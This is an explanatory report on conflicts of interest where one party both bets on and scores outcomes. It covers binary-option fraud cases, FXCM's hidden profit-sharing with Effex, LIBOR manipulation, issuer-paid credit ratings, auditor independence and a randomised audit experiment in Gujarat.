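Spot Option's rule was less strict, requiring turnover of at least 25 times the bonus alone, or $125,000 in the same example. The average loss on that is $15,625, slightly more than the whole account. But a $1,000 bonus on the same deposit would require only $25,000 of trading and cost $3,125 on average, leaving most of the money. At these payouts, the SEC's statement that the requirement "virtually guaranteed" that investors lost most or all of their money before they met it is true for large bonuses but not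 for small ones. Under the Cartu rule, the expected loss is 3.75 times the account, whatever the size of the bonus.

According to the CFTC, Jonathan Cartu and his managers told brokers to present the bonus to customers as helpful, but told the brokers themselves that it kept money in the system. Refunds worked the same way. A customer who complained about a loss might get a "risk free trade," which typically carried a turnover requirement of ten times the refunded amount.

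Spot Option told its clients to keep at least 70 percent of deposits. Its template for call centres based commissions on deposits minus withdrawals, so call-centre staff also earned less when customers withdrew money. Between December 2014 and June 2016, customers across all its clients withdrew only 18 to 25 percent of what they deposited each month.

### The Yukom judgment and the Elbaz conviction

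The CFTC sued Yukom, four related companies and four individuals in August 2019. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2019) alleged that the business took the other side of its customers' trades, and that these trades were book entries whose outcomes "can be and are manipulated." Only Cohen appeared in court to defend himself. According to his later consent order, customers deposited more than $165 million and withdrew about $52 million. They therefore lost roughly 68 percent of their deposits, close to Spot Option's average across all its clients.

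In January 2025, Judge Jeremy Daniel ordered the five companies and the other three individuals to pay $451.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overseas Firms to Pay $451.6 Million in US Bogus Options Case* (2025). The total consists of $112.9 million in restitution and a penalty of three times that amount, $338.7 million. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders International Enterprise To Pay Over $451 Million* reports that the court found the defendants had manipulated risk settings to limit or prevent winning trades.

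The court made that finding by default, so nobody contested the evidence. When a defendant fails to appear, a court generally accepts the facts properly set out in the complaint. In another CFTC default order, the judge wrote that the allegations were "hereby taken as true." The Yukom judgment therefore establishes what the defendants owe but adds little evidence that anyone altered a trade. Payment is also doubtful, since the companies were offshore and none of the eight defendants came to court.

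US authorities arrested Lee Elbaz, Yukom's former chief executive, while she was on holiday in New York. On August 7, 2019, a Maryland jury convicted her of one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and three of wire fraud. The three wire-fraud counts concerned two emails and a telephone call to victims in Maryland. The appeals court's opinion, in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Lee Elbaz*, describes staff who used false names, lied about their experience, pay and location, and stopped customers from withdrawing money.

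Israel Hayom's *Israeli woman convicted in 145m scheme to defraud investors* (2019) reported that Elbaz had also rigged the odds. The jury did not have to decide that to convict her, because lying to customers to get their money is fraud even if every option settles correctly. The appeals court's summary of the scheme does not mention altered trades. Her conviction is the best-tested result in any of these cases, but it proves only that she lied to customers.

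Lee Elbaz was originally sentenced to 22 years in prison on December 19, 2019, although the CFTC's 2025 announcement says 20 years. The SEC gives the sentence as 264 months, and the Justice Department's log of the case, *United States v. Lee Elbaz*, also gives 22 years. The appeals court upheld that term in 2022. The CFTC's staff most likely confused the sentence with the statutory maximum for a single count, which was 20 years, as Abdel-Qader (2019) noted in *Lee Elbaz Gets 22 Years in Prison on Binary Options Fraud*. Because there were four counts, the judge could go higher. The sentence could have been reduced later, but the Justice Department's log listed no reduction as of September 2023. The CFTC's announcement also repeats a $28 million restitution order that the appeals court had set aside because it covered foreign victims, so the agency does not seem to have followed later developments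 in the case.

Five of her subordinates who pleaded guilty received much shorter sentences, of between four and fourteen months. Cohen, who received at least $7 million from the business, was sentenced to five and a half years. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Yakov Cohen, et al* lists sentences of up to three years for other staff, and the dismissal in April 2026 of the charges against one defendant.

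### What customers could have detected

A customer could have used the payout shown on the screen to work out what share of trades they had to win to break even. Requesting a withdrawal was another good test, particularly before accepting a bonus, although a broker that honours a small withdrawal may still refuse a large one.

Customers' losses were weak evidence that a platform had altered results, because most customers would also lose on honest options. According to the CFTC's agreed findings with Cohen, about 95 percent of Yukom's customers lost money, but honest options can produce a similar rate. If each trade has an even chance of a 75 percent gain or a 100 percent loss, a customer needs at least 58 wins in 100 trades of equal size to be ahead, and about 93 percent of customers will fall short.

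The win rate is more informative, but measuring it takes many trades. Suppose a hidden setting has cut a customer's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent. The customer would need about 620 trades to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the cut, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At $25 a trade and the same payouts, the customer would lose around $3,300 over those trades. Detecting a cut to 40 percent with the same reliability would take about 150 trades and around $1,100 in losses.

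That assumes the setting stays the same. A customer might win 60 of the first 100 trades on "low," at $25 each, and make $125. Encouraged, the customer might then deposit more, raise the stake to $250 and win 40 of the next 100 on "high," losing $7,500. The customer would have lost $7,375 overall, but the win rate across all 200 trades would be 50 percent, as expected from a fair coin.

Someone who compared the results before and after the larger deposit would see a difference that chance alone would produce only a few times in a thousand. Few customers would think to make this comparison, since the suspicious part of the record begins with a run of wins. Even if one did, a broker with thousands of customers could answer that a few of them were bound to have luck like that.

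Comparing individual trades with public prices had a better chance of exposing a strike price that had moved by a wide margin, if the customer had saved screenshots at purchase and expiry. It would not have caught a one-cent spread or a two-second delay, because data services ordinarily differ by that much.

Pooling many customers' trades would not necessarily have shown that the platform altered results. If the SEC is right that investors won half their trades on average, the extra wins on "low" roughly offset the extra losses on "high," and the overall win rate looks fair. An investigator would have to compare win rates under each setting, using the platform's own record of who was on which setting and when.

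## Separations required of brokers and trading venues

The binary-option websites could cheat in many ways because one firm took the bet, worked out the result, held the customer's money and kept the only records. American law on exchange-traded options gives these tasks to different parties, and most of its rules predate the websites.

### What the American rules take away from the broker

The joint alert from the CFTC and SEC explains that a firm may not sell commodity options to ordinary Americans from its own website. Unless the customer is worth more than $5 million, the trade must happen on a designated contract market (a CFTC-approved exchange) or on certain exempt or foreign exchanges. On a designated exchange, the broker passes on the order, another trader takes the other side, and the exchange decides who won.

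An exchange may still prefer one result to another. Nadex, for example, has an affiliate that trades on its market. The Commodity Exchange Act requires exchanges to "minimize conflicts of interest" in their decisions but does not forbid such conflicts.

The Act also limits exchanges to contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation." This idea goes back to 1921. According to the CFTC's history, Congress that year required a grain exchange to be at a market where enough physical grain was sold for the sales to show its value. The market also needed a recognised official weighing and inspection service, so an inspector decided the grade.

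Some event contracts let a trader control the outcome, even on a neutral exchange. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports a CFTC warning about contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. A speaker who buys 1,000 "yes" contracts at 20 cents each can make $800 by saying the word specified in the contract.

Since 1936, brokers have also had to keep customers' margin apart from their own money. The Act requires them to treat it as the customer's property, "separately accounted for." This rule guards against brokers spending deposits or treating withdrawals as their own losses, but it doesn't improve customers' odds of making money. Australia introduced reporting rules for client money in April 2018, but 78 percent of one provider's Australian clients lost money in the year from December 2018, compared with about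 80 percent across nine providers in 2016–17.

CFTC Regulation 38.551 requires an exchange to keep data "sufficient to reconstruct all transactions within a reasonable period of time," and to be able to follow each order from receipt to completion. An investigator can use these records to recompute a disputed result.

Since 1923, the firms that clear trades have also reported large traders' positions to the government every day. Critics complained that this scared off big buyers and depressed grain prices, and the Secretary of Agriculture suspended the reports in 1927 and again in 1932. After the first suspension, officials concluded that the reports had not discouraged big buyers.

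In the 1922 Act, Congress also gave the power to close an exchange to a commission made up of the Secretary of Agriculture, the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General, who had no share in the exchange's fees. But exchanges still do much of the daily supervision themselves, and they can certify that their own new contracts comply with the law. *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CFTC warned the prediction market Kalshi to expect charges over contracts it had allegedly offered without notifying the agency. Kalshi called this a procedural error involving a handful of contracts, many of which were not live.

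### FXCM and Effex

Separating a broker from its customers' counterparty achieves little if the two secretly share the profits. FXCM, a New York firm that sold currency trading to the public, secretly shared profits with its customers' counterparty for about four years.

Until about 2007, FXCM ran a dealing desk that set prices and took the other side of customers' trades. It then moved most customers to a "No Dealing Desk" service, in which banks and other market makers quoted prices and FXCM sent each trade to the one with the best quote. FXCM told customers that it earned a markup on each trade and had no stake in whether they made money. On its website, it promised "No conflict of interest between broker and trader," according to the CFTC's order of February 6, 2017, *In the Matter of Forex Capital Markets, LLC*.

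In 2009, FXCM's founders, Dror Niv and William Ahdout, and others at the firm planned a computer program that would trade against these customers. They hired a high-frequency trader to build it and promised him 30 percent of its trading profits, with FXCM keeping the other 70 percent. Early in 2010, FXCM's compliance staff warned that the program might contradict the firm's marketing. FXCM decided that the trader should run it from his own company. He formed the company in March and resigned from FXCM in April, and both sides agreed to keep the same split. The order calls the company "HFT Co," but FX Markets' *Effex used last look tactics to cheat FXCM clients, NFA states* identifies it as Effex Capital, based on a complaint by the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body.

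Effex paid FXCM's parent company $21 for every million dollars of trades. The fee was nominally based on volume, the kind of income FXCM had told customers it earned, but both sides believed that $21 was about 70 percent of Effex's profit, which implies a profit of $30 per million. When profits fell well below that, they cut the payment to $16, or 70 percent of about $23, starting in September 2011. In its monthly accounts, FXCM took Effex's profit or loss and subtracted 30 percent.

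Effex paid FXCM about $77 million between 2010 and 2014. If that was 70 percent of the profit, Effex made about $110 million from trading with FXCM's customers. At $16 to $21 per million traded, the payments imply between $3.7 trillion and $4.8 trillion of trades.

The CFTC (2017) said in its press release that Effex passed on 70 percent of its revenue, but the order describes a share of profits. The order also dates the first agreement with Effex to March 1, 2010, three weeks before the date it gives for Effex's formation. Neither discrepancy affects the finding that FXCM gained when its customers lost.

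In return for the payments, FXCM let Effex win every tie with another market maker, showed it the others' quotes in real time, and added a smaller markup to Effex's prices than to theirs. Effex could therefore see the best rival quote and match it whenever it wanted the trade.

FXCM also let Effex hold an order briefly and fill it at the price from the start or the end of the delay, whichever was better for Effex. Suppose a customer orders 100,000 euros at $1.3000 each. If the price rises to $1.3001 during the delay, Effex charges the new price and the customer pays $10 more. If it falls to $1.2999, Effex charges the old price and the customer misses a $10 saving.

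FXCM hid this arrangement from customers. In 2011 it published a chart of its market makers that named seven banks and put Effex, the largest by far, under "All Others." When an anonymous post on a trading forum described the arrangement in 2012, FXCM replied that it did not own Effex. This was literally true, because the trader owned the whole company. Checking who owned Effex would not have revealed the arrangement, but FXCM's monthly invoices did show signs of it, because they described the sums due as "P&L," or profit and loss.

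The NFA was independent of FXCM and did not share in the profits, but it relied on the firm for information. When the NFA asked FXCM directly, a compliance officer replied in October 2013 that FXCM had no direct or indirect interest in any firm that traded with its retail customers. In April 2014, an officer described the trader as a former "consultant," although he had been a managing director.

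FXCM, its parent and the two founders settled without admitting or denying the findings. Their joint penalty was $7 million, about 9 percent of what Effex had paid. A fine of that size would not deter anyone on its own, even if detection were certain. FXCM and its founders also had to give up their US registrations permanently, which was the more serious sanction. The firm had more than 20,000 active retail accounts. The order does not estimate how much the arrangement cost customers. According to a company filing on CapEdge, the NFA alleged that Effex routinely took half of FXCM's daily orders. FXCM had expected 25 to 30 percent at the start.

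### Why three regulators banned the product

European, British and Australian regulators banned the sale of binary options to retail customers. ESMA's ban began on July 2, 2018, and ran for three months at a time. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made its ban permanent from April 2, 2019. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) followed on May 3, 2021, and later extended its ban to 2031.

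ESMA and ASIC relied heavily on the share of customers who lost money. The figures below come from ESMA's *Product Intervention Analysis Measure on Binary Options* (2018) and ASIC's *Product intervention* (2021). "Up-down" options are roughly even bets on whether a price will rise or fall, and "volatility" options have a range of strike prices and chances of winning.

| Regulator | Firms and period | Trades that customers won | Accounts or clients that lost money |
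|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA | Firm A, July 2015 to December 2016 | 54% | 83% |
| ESMA | Firm B, up-down options, 2016 | 50.7% | 83.3% |
| ESMA | Firm B, volatility options, 2016 | 44.9% | 73.7% |
| ESMA | Firm C, June 2015 to March 2017 | 49% | 85% |
| ESMA | Ten providers, January to August 2017 | not given | 87% on average |
| ASIC | Nine providers, 2016–17 | not given | about 80% |

Firms A, B and C reported their own figures, and nobody checked them independently. Even so, the figures do not suggest that the firms rigged results. Firm A's customers won more than half their trades, but 83 percent of accounts still lost money. The firm told its regulator that its options were worth, on average, 83 percent of what customers paid for them. At another firm, the average customer made 100 to 200 trades a year, enough for a disadvantage of this size to outweigh most people's luck.

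ASIC estimated that customers of the five licensed Australian providers lost a net A$490 million in 2018. It based this on the providers' revenue from about 140 million trades, which works out at A$3.50 a trade. In Britain, the FCA expected its ban to save consumers up to £17 million a year.

Some firms asked ESMA to exempt options traded on an exchange or similar venue. An honest exchange can ensure that these options settle correctly, but ESMA refused because they would still lose customers money on average and be of little use for hedging.

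ASIC also considered a proposal from one respondent to its consultation for risk warnings, a published pricing method, checks on each client's suitability and limits on inducements. It concluded that these would leave the main risks largely unchanged and cost providers more than a ban. Four of the five licensed providers supported the ban, but they had less business left to lose. Their retail clients had fallen from more than 280,000 to under 12,000 after ASIC warned them in April 2019 about serving customers in countries that restricted such products.

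*European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018), which renewed the ban that September, exempted options that separated the provider's profit from the customer's result. The option had to run for at least 90 days and have an approved prospectus, and the provider had to be fully hedged throughout, meaning that a matching trade elsewhere would cover whatever it owed the customer. Neither the provider nor the rest of its group could make a profit or loss on the option, apart from charges disclosed beforehand. ESMA reasoned that such providers are "not incentivised to misreport underlying prices or to speculate against the client."

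Germany's regulator, BaFin, told ESMA that it had received no complaints about one such product, the inline warrant, which pays out if a price stays within a set range. When the Dutch regulator, the AFM (2019), adopted a national ban, it kept an exemption for providers that earned only disclosed charges. The FCA's *Product intervention measures for retail binary options* (2019) rejected the exemption. The FCA accepted that a longer term might discourage compulsive gambling, but said that the options were still priced like fixed-odds bets and were unlikely to make money for customers over time. The rejection had little effect on British firms, since the FCA believed none of them sold such options to retail customers.

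ESMA and the FCA disagreed about how much of the harm came from the provider's conflict of interest and how much from the bet itself. The FCA is right that hedging does not improve the customer's odds, but the 90-day minimum limits losses. In ESMA's standard example, a customer loses an average of 10 euros on a 100-euro option. At that rate, someone who makes 150 short trades a year loses 1,500 euros, while someone who buys four consecutive 90-day options on the same terms loses 40 euros. A customer could still hold many long options at once, and ESMA worried that providers would design them to encourage frequent trading.

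### When a firm may bet against its customers

ESMA restricted contracts for difference (CFDs) rather than banning them, even though their sellers had a conflict of interest and customer losses were high. In a CFD, the customer and provider settle the change in an asset's price between the start and end of the trade. RPC's *ESMA cracks down on the sale of binary options and CFDs* cites studies in which 74 to 89 percent of retail customers typically lost money on CFDs, much the same as on binary options. Firms could keep selling CFDs under conditions that included a guaranteed limit on a customer's losses, restrictions on trading incentives, and a standard warning that states what share of the provider's retail accounts lose money.

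In the United States, a firm may take the other side of ordinary customers' currency options if it registers as a retail foreign exchange dealer. FXCM was registered as one, and its old dealing desk had openly traded against customers. The CFTC punished it for denying to customers that it had a conflict of interest and for lying to the NFA. In futures, the 1936 Act allowed a broker to take the other side of a customer's order with the customer's prior consent.

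Bookmakers routinely bet against their customers. In Britain they need a licence from the Gambling Commission and must let customers take unresolved disputes to an independent adjudicator for free. A bookmaker sets the odds on a horse race, but racecourse officials decide which horse won. Currency and CFD dealers have more control because they quote their own prices. Their customers are protected mainly by being able to compare those prices with others, which is a poor way to detect small differences and short delays.

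### Prediction markets that own trading firms

Yang's *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* reports that several prediction markets run trading arms. If such an arm trades on its parent's exchange, the exchange gains from some results and also decides how contracts settle.

On July 30, 2026, the CFTC proposed conflict-of-interest rules for affiliates of the entities it regulates. Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* attributes the proposal to recent growth in markets with such affiliates, especially prediction markets and digital-asset derivatives. Comments were due 60 days after publication, which would be early October if the proposal was published on August 6, as Willkie's *Potential New Conflicts of Interest Rules for Affiliates of CFTC-Regulated Entities* (2026) expected. Until a final rule takes effect, exchanges remain under the general duty to minimise conflicts.

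Proposed Regulation 38.852(c) would ban an exchange's affiliates from trading on it for their own account, with an exception for genuine market makers. The CFTC considers general procedures for managing conflicts inadequate here because, as Willkie explains, every trade between the affiliate and an outsider affects the exchange's finances. According to K&L Gates' *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny* (2026), the agency also identified the risks that the exchange might pass the affiliate confidential information it holds as a supervisor, or supervise the affiliate less strictly than other traders.

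The exception exists because traders avoid a new exchange where they can't find anyone to trade with, and an in-house market maker is always there to quote a price. In return, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Affiliations*, the exchange could not give its affiliate better fees, priority in matching or better access. The two would also need separate staff, technology and offices. These conditions would rule out favours much like those FXCM gave Effex, which won every tie, saw its rivals' quotes, and used FXCM's employees, servers and rooms.

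These conditions limit what the exchange can do for its affiliate, but the two remain under common ownership, so the exchange's group still profits when the affiliate wins. The CFTC addresses this by barring the affiliate from taking directional positions, meaning bets on one outcome. O'Boyle (2026), in *CFTC Rule Proposal*, found it unclear how the agency would enforce parts of this rule.

Enforcement is difficult because ordinary market making routinely creates such positions. Suppose an affiliate buys 1,000 "yes" contracts at 74 cents and sells them all at 76. It makes $20 whatever the answer is. If it sells only 400 before the contract settles, it still owns 600, and it makes $164 if the answer is "yes" but loses $436 if it is "no." Its parent then has a reason to prefer "yes," because that answer is worth $600 more to the affiliate. The affiliate's trading records may look the same as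 if it had made a deliberate bet. A limit on how much the affiliate may hold at settlement would be easier to check, but the affiliate might then have to stop quoting prices just when other traders most wanted to get out.

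## Separations required of benchmark setters, rating agencies and auditors, and whether they worked

Investors and lenders rely on exchanges, which settle their own contracts, but also on scores from parties that never trade with them. Banks supply the figures behind interest-rate benchmarks, agencies rate bonds, and accountants audit company accounts, much as paid outsiders test AI models. These scorers have a stake in the results because of their own investments or because the company they score pays them.

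### LIBOR

For decades, lenders around the world used LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, to calculate payments on loans, mortgages and derivatives. Each working day, the large banks on a panel each estimated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, ran the process. The calculation discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest. A bank could submit an estimate without having borrowed anything that day.

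The same banks held derivatives whose value depended on LIBOR. If 16 banks honestly submit 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.15 percent, dropping the four highest and four lowest leaves 3.04 to 3.11, which average 3.075. If the bank at 3.06 submits 3.20 instead, the 3.20 is dropped, but 3.12 is no longer among the four highest and replaces 3.06 in the average, which rises to 3.0825. If that bank is due three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion, it earns an extra $187,500 from the increase of 0.0075 percentage points.

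Trimming limited what one bank could do. An absurdly high submission would have moved a plain average a long way, but here raising a submission above 3.12 has no further effect. The bank can therefore get the full benefit from a figure only 0.06 points too high, which an outsider could hardly tell from an honest opinion. Trimming also protects poorly against collusion. If the four lowest banks all submit 3.20, the average rises by 0.04 points, worth $1 million on the same position.

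In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about $450 million, partly because its traders had asked the staff who submitted its LIBOR figures for numbers that suited their trading positions. Mondaq's *IOSCO consultation report on financial benchmarks* lists the first British remedies as statutory regulation of LIBOR submissions and a new administrator for the rate. NYSE Euronext, a stock-exchange company, won the tender to replace the British Bankers' Association as administrator, according to CLMR's *IOSCO publishes Principles for Financial Benchmarks*.

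*Principles for Financial Benchmarks*, published in July 2013 by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, sets out 19 standards for benchmark rates. The standards make the administrator responsible for managing conflicts of interest, overseeing third parties and publishing a required minimum of information about its method. Gary Gensler, the CFTC chairman who co-led the work, told Hedgeweek that the rates also had to be "anchored in observable transactions."

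The new administrator had less reason than a bankers' association to tolerate bad submissions, but the submissions still came from banks with positions tied to LIBOR. Basing the rate on actual loans was difficult because banks had largely stopped making unsecured three-month loans to one another. IOSCO reviewed the administrators of LIBOR and its European and Japanese counterparts in 2014 and called for further reform, "particularly with respect to data sufficiency," Mondo Visione reported.

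Regulators eventually gave up on LIBOR. In 2018 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a replacement for the dollar rate, SOFR, which it calculates from overnight loans secured by US government debt. The last dollar LIBOR panel closed in June 2023. A bank that wants to move SOFR has to borrow or lend large sums at unfavourable rates, whereas a false LIBOR submission cost it nothing. But SOFR doesn't measure the rate at which banks can borrow unsecured, as LIBOR was meant to, so it rises much less when lenders begin to doubt the banks.

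### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the company or bank that issues a bond has usually paid for its rating, and it can hire another agency if it dislikes the result. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) notes that before the mortgage crisis, issuers of mortgage-backed securities hired and fired the agencies that rated them.

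Letting issuers choose their rating agency inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one notch, the smallest step on the rating scale. If an issuer gets a preliminary rating from all three and hires the agency that gave the highest, its rating will be 0.85 notches too high on average.

Rating agencies also seem to have favoured the issuers who paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods could explain a constant gap, but they less easily explain one that grows with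 the business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their ratings predicted later downgrades. Neither study could assign the payment arrangement at random, so the evidence for bias is good but not conclusive.

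In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay them upfront. An agency could then give a harsh opinion without losing that fee, but it could still lose the issuer's future business.

In May 2010, the US Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have an independent board choose which agency gave each new structured product (a security built from a pool of loans or other debts) its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system as it found necessary or appropriate. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report compared an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme, and other ways of paying the agencies. The report recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held one in 2013 but never created the board.

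Congress had left the decision to the SEC, so the proposal could lapse without anyone formally rejecting it. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially approved. The first objection is serious because a board would need some way to reward accurate agencies, and it can take years to learn whether a rating was right.

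### Company audits

US law has required publicly traded companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s. The company pays the auditor and is more likely to replace it after a critical report. Arthur Andersen was the auditor in three of the largest accounting failures around 2000, at Waste Management, Enron and WorldCom. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which still had companies pay their auditors but limited the relationship in several ways. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that most of these limits improved the appearance of independence more than independence itself.

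The best-known limit is on consulting and other non-audit services, which by 1999 brought the major accounting firms 66 percent of their revenue. An auditor that also sells consulting has more to lose by offending the client. The SEC tried to ban several of these services in 2000. Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit wrote a letter defending the sale of both auditing and consulting to the same client, and Enron's chairman sent it to the agency as his own. After 46 members of Congress questioned the plan, the SEC settled for making companies disclose the fees. Sarbanes-Oxley later banned many of the services, though not tax work.

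Research up to 2005 did not settle whether consulting fees biased audits. Moore and colleagues cite three studies that suggest they did and six that leave the matter in dispute. At the SEC's hearings, the accounting firms had said nobody could point to a single audit tainted by consulting. Moore and colleagues reply that nobody can prove smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer either. That is a fair answer to the demand for a single case, but research had not shown an effect of consulting fees as clearly as it shows the effect of smoking in large groups of people.

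Sarbanes-Oxley also makes the partner in charge of an audit hand it over after five years. The accounting firm may stay indefinitely, so the new partner inherits both the client's fees and a colleague's past decisions. Several older studies found that audits got worse as the relationship lengthened, which supports some form of rotation. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to rotate the firms too, but Congress did not agree. Opponents said rotating firms would be costly and a new auditor would know too little about the company. Studies of compulsory firm rotation had mixed results, but the European Union has required it since 2016, generally after ten years.

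The cooling-off rule deals with auditors who hope to work for the client. An accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Moore and colleagues mistakenly describe the rule as covering moves from client to auditor, and criticize it for ignoring the more common move from auditor to client. They are right that the rule is narrow, since an auditor can still leave for a less senior job at the client at any time. The case for a longer or wider ban rests on indirect evidence, such as experiments in which a superficial affiliation changed how people interpreted ambiguous information.

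Accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another until a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, gained the power to inspect and punish them. Outside inspection might help because a firm can overrule its own reviewers, as Andersen's senior managers did when its internal standards group objected to Enron's accounting. But inspection is useful only if the firm can't prepare for it. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included altering past audit work after its staff obtained stolen information about which audits the board would inspect. A former board employee had brought some of that information with him when he joined KPMG.

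The 2006 article proposes stricter rules, under which a company would hire its auditor for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and could not dismiss it during that time. The auditor would sell nothing else, its staff could not take jobs with the client, and another firm would take over when the period ended. The article also discusses a scheme by the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen in which companies buy insurance against lawsuits over false accounts. The insurer, which loses money when the accounts turn out to be wrong, hires the auditor.

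### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on who should hire and pay an auditor comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

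The system already had safeguards like those for company auditors. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

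The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
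- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors at those plants had reported that 7 percent of airborne particle readings were above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

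Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges'.

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both. Over the two years, a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new system than under the old one.

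The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This pattern is consistent with how the regulator responded to violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

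The estimate for emissions is less secure than the one for false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Those plants had a record of violations, so the researchers think the high readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking would achieve alone. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each. The researchers argue persuasively that the parts depend on one another, though the experiment did not test this. They reason that without rechecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business with a reputation for leniency, and if the fee were too low,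 even a randomly assigned auditor would skip measurements.

Accuracy pay started a year late, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at new-system plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others just as the bonus began. This comparison is not random, so anything else that changed at the new-system plants that season could have contributed. The evidence for rechecks is weaker. Late in the second year, audit firms that had recently had a client's plant rechecked reported more accurately at old-system plants, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might recheck those plants too. They did not become more accurate at new-system plants, where the colleges had been rechecking readings for nearly two years. The researchers can also reject the idea that auditors became more honest simply because they were better off, since the same firms would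 then have improved everywhere, but they can't reject the possibility that the higher fee made auditors more afraid of losing the work.

The package would be hardest to apply in fields where results cannot be remeasured. A college can sample the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can check a bond rating that way, and two accountants may honestly disagree about the value of an asset. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and recheckers might eventually collude.

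### Bias that auditors do not intend

Gujarat's auditors must often have known their readings were false, but Moore and colleagues argue that company auditors more often favour a client without realising it. They describe how this could develop over four years. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation in the hope that the client will correct it, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding it together.

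In experiments published in 2010, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest firms five ambiguous accounting cases. They asked some to imagine that the company had hired them and others to imagine that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. No money depended on the answers, and the consent form's title, "Auditor independence and bias," probably made everyone more careful.

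In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company that experts had valued at $14 million. Each agent also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents privately estimated the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The type of reward agents received (a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business) made no significant difference to these estimates.

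This suggests that a fixed fee will not remove bias from someone who still works for one side. But the accuracy bonus was only $3 or $6, and the participants were not professionals. The Gujarat package changed who the auditor worked for as well as the pay, and it succeeded with measurements that leave little room for judgment, so the two sets of results are compatible. Penalties and rechecks can deter an auditor from inventing a number, but preventing an honest but slanted valuation may require an auditor the company did not choose.

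### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is the usual remedy when regulators allow a conflict to continue, but when bias is unintended, it is hard for readers to know how much to discount an estimate. In the company-valuation experiment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million. A reader who believed them and subtracted that amount from their $17.6 million estimate would still be $2.7 million above the experts' estimate.

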